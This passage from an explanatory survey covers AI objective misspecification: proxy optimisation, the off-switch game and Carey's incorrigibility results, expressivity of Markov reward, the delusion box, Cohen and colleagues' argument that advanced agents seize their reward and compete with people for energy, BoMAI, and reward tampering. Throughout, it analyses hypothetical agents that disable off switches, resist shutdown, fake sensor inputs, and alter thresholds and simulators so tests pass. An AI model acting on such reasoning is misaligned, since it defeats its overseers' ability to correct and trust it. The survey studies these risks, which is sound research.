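is compact for every level $u$, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually brings the person down to it, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every increasing proxy that omits an attribute, and for every method of optimisation that gets the proxy to its limit. But it relies on the attributes competing. If cleaner floors cost the supervisor nothing else of value, a robot that cares only about floors does no harm.

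The outcome changes if the robot leaves every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was, because a suitable proxy then rises only when real utility rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can guarantee improvement by updating the proxy at regular intervals if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions, and always works on the attributes that matter most at the time. The robot must also not interfere with the updates.

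In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe. Their "reward function" $r^*$ assigns numbers to outcomes, so it is a utility function in the sense used here. The agent knows how its environment works and maximises a proxy, $\hat r$.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Let $V_0$ be the best expected value that a policy chosen without information can achieve, and $\bar V$ the best that comes from maximising an objective chosen without information. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two and count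 anything below it as catastrophic. An agent that stays above the threshold must have a proxy that carries at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, and $\bar\sigma$ is the spread of results from the uninformed objective. The last factor is a distance between two coin-toss distributions, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer has to supply a list of good outcomes long enough to include one that turns out to be possible.

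Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any given outcome, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. For a coding agent, though, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues guess that specifying one might take terabytes and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of them.

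The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a similar one. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help, but they assume that all outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable. A designer who tells an agent to "keep the lights on" relies on much more generalisation than the second version allows.

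In their example of a failure, an agent manages a power grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimisation can make a poor proxy useful. However few bits the designer supplies, some proxy does better than $V_0$ when optimised to a limited degree, as long as the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. Developers already limit optimisation when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early, though this also limits how useful the system can be.

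### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell and Norvig think the standard model is probably wrong in the long run. Their earlier editions described the goal of AI as building systems that maximise expected utility, with the objective supplied by the designers. The fourth edition drops the assumption that the machine has a fixed, known objective. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the case for general readers with three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The textbook itself has changed less than its preface suggests, since Russell and Norvig admit that almost all its technical material still follows the standard model. (Russell and Norvig's fourth edition came out in April 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, and it still appears to be the latest.)

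The formal version of their proposal is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to achieve a human's objective without knowing exactly what it is. The machine treats the human's actions as evidence of the objective, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this evidence may not be enough when an action suits more than one goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the human takes an action that is the only good one for the first goal and one of two equally good ones for the second. Even if the human never makes mistakes, the machine's belief in the first goal rises only from 1/2 to 2/3.

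*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, which is 0 if the robot is off.

Imagine a cleaning robot of this kind that is considering waxing a wooden floor. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the supervisor would be pleased, worth +1, and 0.4 that the wax would ruin the floor, worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a supervisor who knows about floors will allow the waxing when it would help and press the switch when it wouldn't. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$. The robot gains 0.4 by leaving the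 decision to the supervisor, and the gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Probability that waxing is good | Act at once | Wait for the supervisor | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Write $U_a$ for the action's value to the human. With a rational human, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

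$$\Delta = \min\{\, \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0) \,\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision is useful information about $U_a$. The robot would have no such reason to leave alone a switch that lightning might trip at random.

The formula also shows why the original keypad robot would not benefit from waiting. It maximises a signal that is never below 0, so by its own standard no action is worse than being off. The second term and the gain are therefore both 0, however unsure the robot is about floors.

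If the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.6 - e$ in the first row of the table, and the robot does better to act alone once $e$ exceeds 0.4. In the third row, that threshold is 0.01. A confident robot therefore has reason to bypass even a fairly reliable supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

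Making the robot as unsure as possible isn't a solution either, because a robot that can't tell good proposals from bad ones is of little use. Another limitation is that the switch is the game's only source of information. A robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### When the uncertainty is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results assume the robot's uncertainty is correct. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) People most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake, which may be in the robot's prior or in its model of what people value.

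Carey gives the robot a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, more than the safe action either way, so nothing the human recommends can change its choice. The robot's uncertainty about $\theta$ doesn't cover this mistake. In 5% of cases the robot loses 50, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95% add at most 1.9, so the expected payoff is negative.

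An off switch doesn't help if a faulty robot can decide whether to obey it. If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can secure an expected value of 0.9, but this protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Rewarding the robot so that it is indifferent to shutdown doesn't reliably solve this. In one version of Carey's game, a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch brings the problem back.

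Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct, and left misspecified models to future work. In a later paper, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed a check in which the robot follows orders for a trial period, tests whether its model predicts them, and defers permanently if the model fails. Carey replies that the robot's error can also affect the check. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its predictions will look perfect, and it may keep choosing the bad one after the trial.

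*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts Carey's result as a limit on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to cooperate when its creators try to correct it. Carey's alternative combines a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately with a robot that has no incentive to remove it, even if much of the robot's other programming is wrong. Carey doesn't reject assistance games, and considers it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

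## Whether every goal can be expressed as reward

A designer who knows exactly what a machine should do still has to put the goal into a form the machine can use. In reinforcement learning, that form is a single number after each step, called the reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of these rewards.

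Sutton and three colleagues later made a bolder proposal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. None of these abilities needs its own reward. Silver and colleagues also expect the choice of reward to matter little, since a squirrel that maximised its survival time would need much the same skills.

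The two hypotheses are easy to confuse. Sutton's is about which goals can be expressed as a numerical reward, while the later one, from Silver and colleagues, is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing such a goal. The later hypothesis could be true even if some goals have no reward function, because pursuing one goal that does have one might be enough to produce intelligence. But Silver and colleagues also claim that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk, and critics have mostly attacked that claim.

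In the main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that one number may be enough for learning or imitation, but point out that maximizing a weighted sum can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose, with invented scores, that the keypad robot can clean loudly (10 for cleanliness, 0 for quiet), do nothing (0 and 10) or sweep gently (4 and 4). The supervisor judges by whichever score is lower, and therefore prefers sweeping. But if cleanliness has weight $w$ and quiet has weight $1-w$, one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so sweeping, which always scores 4, is never chosen. The designer could instead send the lower score as the reward. That works for one step, but if the scores build up over many steps, the right reward depends on how much cleanliness and quiet the robot has already provided.

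Vamplew and colleagues also think it is dangerous to give an agent a single number to maximize. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and ends up inventing technologies and founding a company to collect them. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligence turns everything into paperclips. They would keep the objectives separate, so that people can inspect and adjust the trade-offs. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, a system that had never weighed an animal's safety against production could recognize the trade-off as new, and ask for help or shut down. But keeping objectives separate doesn't help with values that nobody has listed.

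### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable.

Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, either one is preferred or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Continuity means that, in such a ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is preferred.

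These four already guarantee a utility function $u$ over histories, and from there a reward is easy to construct: after each step, pay the agent the amount by which that step raised $u$. The trouble is that this payment can depend on everything that has happened so far. Most of reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Take two histories $A$ and $B$ and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The difference in utility between them must then change by a factor that depends only on $t$:

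$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,], \qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1$$

Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ represent it, with

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Completeness is the easiest of the five to doubt. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it, because indifference counts as a comparison, but someone who has no view on whether justice matters more than mercy does not. A reward function can't leave such a question open, because a designer who assigns a number to each has either ranked them or made them equal, even if unintentionally.

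Independence can also fail when a goal limits an average. Suppose the supervisor wants as much cleaning as possible, provided that noise averages no more than 1 a night. Sweeping gives 0.3 of cleanliness and no noise, while vacuuming gives 1 of cleanliness and 2 of noise. The supervisor prefers sweeping, because vacuuming breaks the limit. If each option is instead mixed with an even chance of staying switched off, sweeping gives an average of 0.15 of cleanliness, and vacuuming gives 0.5 with an average noise of exactly 1. Vacuuming is now within the limit, so the supervisor prefers it. This is a weaker objection to the axiom than it seems, because the noise is still 2 on half the nights, and a supervisor who minded noisy nights rather than the average might not want the mixture at all.

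Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things break both axioms. An animal keeps its temperature and water balance within survivable limits instead of maximising them, which can violate independence in the way the noise limit does. They also argue against completeness, because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on one scale. This argument seems weaker, because the axiom concerns one agent's preferences among its own possible histories, and a grasshopper might have complete preferences even if nobody can rank it against grass.

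### A task that no Markov reward can express

Goals that break the fifth axiom can be ordinary. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must use reward to convey a task to a learner, Bob. They consider three kinds of task. Alice may have a set of acceptable policies, all of which should earn more than any other policy. She may have a partial ordering of policies, with some excellent, some poor and some that she hasn't ranked. Or she may have a partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions Bob might follow, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

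For each kind they prove that some task has no Markov reward function. The proof uses two states and two actions, and Bob has to take each action in exactly one state. Let the keypad robot clean the kitchen and then the hall, and let it either vacuum or mop in each. The supervisor wants it to use each method once. Write $k_V$ and $k_M$ for the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen, and $h_V$ and $h_M$ for those in the hall. The four possible returns are:

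| Kitchen | Hall | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Mop | $k_V+\gamma h_M$ | Yes |
| Mop | Vacuum | $k_M+\gamma h_V$ | Yes |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | $k_V+\gamma h_V$ | No |
| Mop | Mop | $k_M+\gamma h_M$ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to $k_V+k_M+\gamma(h_V+h_M)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards works, whatever the discount. The fifth axiom allows a shared first step to shrink a preference but not to reverse it. It fails here because mopping the hall is better than vacuuming it if the kitchen was vacuumed first, and worse if the kitchen was mopped first.

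The supervisor could still teach this task with the keypad by remembering which method the robot used in the kitchen and entering a 1 in the hall only if it switched methods. To make that reward Markov, the designer has to add the kitchen method to the state. Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends on how the world is described, and a richer description often makes it possible. Abel and colleagues did not allow rewards that depend on the whole history because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, which makes such rewards hard to learn.

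Abel and colleagues found tasks that no reward function can express in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function could express each set. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. But a task that can be expressed in each of two environments may have no single reward function that works in both, so Alice may need to know Bob's environment before she chooses a reward function.

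### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

Expressing a goal as a reward is much easier if only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any fixed, deterministic policy, some reward function makes it optimal. But training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so they require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones. They find that most goals of three familiar types cannot be expressed by a reward that meets this standard.

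When a designer has several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in trivial cases, then, no Markov reward exactly expresses the goal "safety first, and cleanliness only to break ties". The same is true of maximising the worst of several scores, or maximising one score once another has reached a threshold.

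Risk is the second type. A designer might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by maximising the expectation of a concave function of the total, one that rises more and more slowly. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions can't copy the method. If two of them, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5, rank every conceivable trajectory alike, their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ must be related by

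$$G_1=b\,G_2+a, \qquad b>0$$

This changes only the unit and zero point, and leaves the attitude to risk as it was. The result rules out the three standard risk-averse utility functions, contrary to Silver and colleagues' claim. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already received, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state includes it.

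Skalse and Abate call the third type modal, because these goals concern what the agent could do. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, so what actually happens may not show whether it obeyed. If the designer knows a house completely, an ordinary reward function can penalise every state from which there is no way back. But those states differ from house to house, and no single reward function expresses the instruction in every house. This matters for safety because researchers who try to stop agents from causing irreversible side effects often want instructions of this form.

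Specialised algorithms can train agents on many of these goals, so the limits apply to reward and not to machine learning as a whole. The limits still strengthen the misspecification argument. If no reward function exactly captures a goal, a designer who uses one anyway will get the objective at least slightly wrong, even with perfect knowledge of what people want. How much this affects language models is less clear. A score $r(x,y)$ for a complete response can depend on everything in that response, so it avoids many of the problems of rewarding one step at a time.

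### Looser accounts of goals

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude from these results that researchers should treat the reward hypothesis with more care. It is the third of their dogmas, and they think the field should give up the other two, which are modelling environments in detail while neglecting agents and treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should ask whether it does. Abel et al. doubt, for example, that a walk on the beach and a breakfast can always be valued on a single scale. They would also consider goals stated as constraints, in logic or as open-ended exploration, and they count preferences as one more way to state goals.

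Another response keeps the numbers but drops the reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extend AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, to utility functions over whole histories. The agent keeps its weighted mixture of computable environments, but chooses the policy with the highest expected $u(h)$, where $h$ is the entire sequence of actions and percepts. The discounted sum of rewards is one possible $u$, and the percepts no longer need to include a reward at all. (Some hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, so $u$ may have to score histories that end early.)

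For some $u$, no policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ has value $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step always gives more (0.9 at step 10, about 0.909 at step 11), but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make hardly any difference, and they prove that an optimal policy then exists.

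They are interested in this partly because of alignment. They think AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards people gave it, so they want a class of agents whose final goals people can specify directly. The extension makes this mathematically possible, but $u$ still applies only to the agent's actions and perceptions. If $u$ counts camera images of clean floors, the agent can score as well by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens as by cleaning. A commenter on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post that had asked for a version of AIXI based on utility, raised the underlying difficulty that people's preferences are about states of the world, which an agent can't fully observe.

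### Expressing a goal and aiming at it

The goal of keeping a floor clean raises none of the difficulties above. A supervisor who wants the floor to be clean at as many steps as possible can satisfy all five axioms, and the rule "1 if the floor is clean, 0 if not" expresses that preference exactly. This doesn't settle whether a robot with this reward would aim at clean floors or at the numbers it receives, and the two aims can lead to different actions once the robot can seize the keypad.

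The theorems don't distinguish these aims, because they treat the reward function as a fixed rule that converts what happens into numbers, and once the keypad is seized, its numbers no longer follow that rule. The theorems don't cover trained systems either. Alice's learner is assumed to maximise reward, and the 2021 proofs explicitly exclude the effect of reward on learning.

A designer can express a goal as numerical reward without making the reward itself the goal. Abel and Ho argue that a number matters to the designer only through the preference it represents. But if a cleaning robot receives a 1 for a clean floor and aims at the reward signal itself, it will value the 1 even when the floor is dirty.

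## Why a reward maximiser would take control of its reward signal

If the keypad robot's goal is the number it receives, simple arithmetic decides whether it should seize the keypad. Over $T$ steps, cleaning earns an expected $0.8T$, while seizing, with its two unpaid steps, earns $T-2$. Seizing is better when

$$T-2 > 0.8\,T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T>10.$$

At ten steps the two options tie at 8. At a hundred steps seizing leads by 98 to 80.

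Whether seizing the signal is better than cleaning also depends on the risk of failure. Suppose the agent gets no reward after a failed attempt. If one attempt in ten fails, seizing is worth $0.9(T-2)$, which is more than cleaning only when $T$ exceeds 18 steps. If one in five fails, seizing is worth $0.8(T-2)$, which is 1.6 less than cleaning for every $T$. Discounting at $\gamma=0.95$ shortens the effective horizon but doesn't remove the incentive, since a safe seizure is worth $0.95^2\times 20\approx 18$, against 16 for cleaning forever.

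If the robot's utility function instead counts rooms cleaned, and it cleans a room every four steps, then seizing the keypad takes up the time it needs to clean half a room. It gains nothing in return, however long the horizon.

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats pressed a lever for stimulation so often that they neglected to eat and sleep. The comparison is loose. The rats had to feel the stimulation before they wanted more of it, whereas a planning agent could choose the keypad without having touched it, because its model predicts the reward.

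### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, took ideal agents patterned on AIXI and gave them control over everything they perceive. Their "delusion box" is a device between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent picks an ordinary action and also a program $d$ for the box, which turns the true observation $o^e$ into the one the agent receives, $o=d(o^e)$. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

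| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to receive a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set goal, as early as possible | Yes, to fake the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to receive a sequence it can easily predict |
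| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, since the box hides what it wants to learn |

The agents don't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that it does, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. The agent's expected reward per step is at least $P$ if it uses the box and at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$ if it doesn't, even if it would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P>1/(2-\bar r)$, which is about 83% when $\bar r$ is 0.8. The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes two, a probability above 1 in 256 is enough.

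Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these results, not full proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*.

Only one of the three agents that use the box receives a reward. The other two have goals defined over their inputs, and an agent that controls its inputs can meet such a goal without changing anything else. An agent wireheads when it can satisfy its goal with inputs of its own making, and maximising a reward signal is one case of this. Not every goal defined over inputs leads to wireheading, though. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on what it observes, but it doesn't wirehead, because it can't learn about the world from inputs it made itself.

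The wireheading argument doesn't strictly need the reward framing, but it does need a goal of this sort, which a robot whose goal is about floors doesn't have. Reward still makes a practical difference, because the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward alone and keep observing the world through an unaltered camera. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

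### The message and what it refers to

The arithmetic above assumes that the robot already values a 1 from a seized keypad. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced learning agent would probably not come to value clean floors instead. A designer might hope that it would, since the rewards have always accompanied clean floors.

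Cohen explains the argument in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with the distal hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, or the proximal hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always agreed so far, so the agent's past rewards support both hypotheses equally.

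An agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment can refute the other hypothesis, because every reward the agent learns from has arrived through the last link of the chain that delivers it. If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and as Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that."

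One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this also requires a signal, such as a button press. The proximal hypothesis could then become "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which would fit the record as well as before. Enough exceptions might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like someone to investigate whether this happens.

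### Six assumptions and their critics

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to a disaster. The most criticised is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen uses "reward" to mean any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. Turner argues that reward shapes a network's habits without becoming its goal, which suggests that a trained agent might never think about reward at all. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, the agent has to use the early rounds to work out what raises the score.

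That answer works for agents that have to learn their task from a signal while they are in use, but it doesn't show that an agent able to trace a signal to its source must want the signal for its own sake. Someone can study how a game awards points and not care about points once the game is over. A language model may also never observe its reward. The argument relies here on something like the reward framing, and only evidence about trained systems can establish how often that framing holds.

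The interviewers also raised the example of evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although most people don't make that their aim. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and selects only on what happens in real life. For example, sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to affect human motives. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on situations that have never come up. This is a reason to expect stronger selection for reward in machines, but only if developers train them that way.

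The argument assumes next that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and looks for information when the information is worth its cost. Suppose the keypad robot gives probability $q$ to the hypothesis that any number entered on the keypad counts. It can spend two steps finding out, and go back to cleaning if the hypothesis is wrong. The test pays when

$$q\,(T-2) > 8.$$

With $q=\tfrac12$ the plan is worthwhile beyond 18 steps, and with $q=0.01$ beyond 802. Cohen accepts that an advanced agent need not plan like this, and has designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't. The pessimistic agent considers many models of the world that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward. Some model will predict a low reward for any plan unlike those the agent has tried, so it avoids such plans.

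Another assumption is that the agent doesn't start out heavily biased towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen expects this to fail for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records the result. Under AIXI's weighting, a hypothesis that takes 30 more bits to describe than another starts with about a billionth of its weight. A keypad robot with that much bias would need a horizon of more than eight billion steps for the test to be worth running. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that already has to understand cameras, computers and people to do its work, because the proximal hypothesis then adds little complexity.

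The agent must also be able to experiment without giving up much. A chess program that can only choose among some twenty moves has hardly any way to test where its reward comes from, while an agent acting in the world has many. An agent with a short horizon gives up more by experimenting, because each experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about.

The remaining assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably gain secure control of its reward, and that it would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it. One interviewer objected that large, well-organised groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Several advanced agents might also keep one another in check. Cohen replies that such agents would gain more by working together to secure all their rewards than by fighting. If designers set one agent to thwart another, Cohen expects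 the balance to last only until one of them makes a mistake. This reply seems reasonable if each agent's only goal is to secure its own reward, but weaker if some of the agents have other goals or care about what happens to people.

### Competition for resources

Cohen argues that an agent that plans far ahead would keep working to protect its reward after taking control of it, rather than sit still and enjoy it as the rats did. People who noticed that it had changed its own reward would switch it off, so it would want to prevent that. Even if people could no longer interfere, other hazards would remain, such as a comet.

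Raising the agent's chance of full reward at each step from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ would add about 900 to its expected total over a billion steps. Its goal doesn't penalise the energy this takes, so the agent would make the improvement and look for the next one. People want some of the same energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for uses like this.

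The claim that a reward maximiser would compete is better supported than the claim that it would leave nothing. Cohen points out that once an agent is almost certain of its reward, doing anything new carries its own risk, which must at some point outweigh a tiny improvement. The second claim also depends on the agent's horizon. For a robot with $\gamma=0.95$, all the reward available after step 200 is worth less than 0.001 today, so the robot has almost no reason to prepare for comets.

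### An agent that stops caring when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, used this dependence on the horizon to design an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks questions and enters rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward it maximises, however capable it is.

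The agent can still learn from earlier episodes, because its designer can choose how much of the past it learns from separately from how far ahead it values reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that its reward eventually reaches at least the level a human mentor would earn in its place.

The safety result needs a further assumption, because BoMAI could come to believe that its reward depends on something outside its box. Cohen and colleagues give it a prior that penalises world-models for the memory they use. They assume that any accurate model in which reward depends on something outside uses more memory than the true model. If so, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI very probably settles on a harmless model and keeps to it. They support the assumption by noting that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory, which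 is suggestive at most.

The guarantee applies only in the limit, and no computer could run the algorithm. The design also leaves BoMAI interested in the reward itself, so it has reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a failure that people could safely tinker with, since nothing outside the room depends on it. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen cautions that if an agent cares about the next hour but could stop the clock that ends the hour, the relevant time is how long it would take to reach the clock.

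### Two routes to a tampered reward

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper, even for an agent with a long horizon. They use causal influence diagrams, which show decisions as squares, the agent's objective as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, so the diagrams can only rule incentives out.

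Let $A_1$ be the agent's action, $S_2$ the state of the world that follows and $R_2$ the reward. Designers want the agent to earn its reward by improving the state:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

The rule that computes the reward is also part of the world, and the agent may be able to change it. Everitt and colleagues write the rule in force at time 2 as $\Theta^R_2$, which adds a second path, $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2$. They call misuse of this path reward function tampering, and seizing the keypad is an example. A third path, $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$, goes through the information the rule uses, where $O_2$ is the observation and $\Theta^O_2$ is whatever links it to the state. A robot that left the keypad alone but showed the supervisor a false picture of the floor would be tampering with the rule's inputs.

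For the first kind of tampering, their test case is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks. It is corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

| How the agent judges its plans | What it does | What the design assumes |
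|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both | Nothing further |
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes to it | Leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user | The function scores states alone, has no side effects and carries no news about how the world works |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Leaves the tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user | The function scores states alone and has no side effects |
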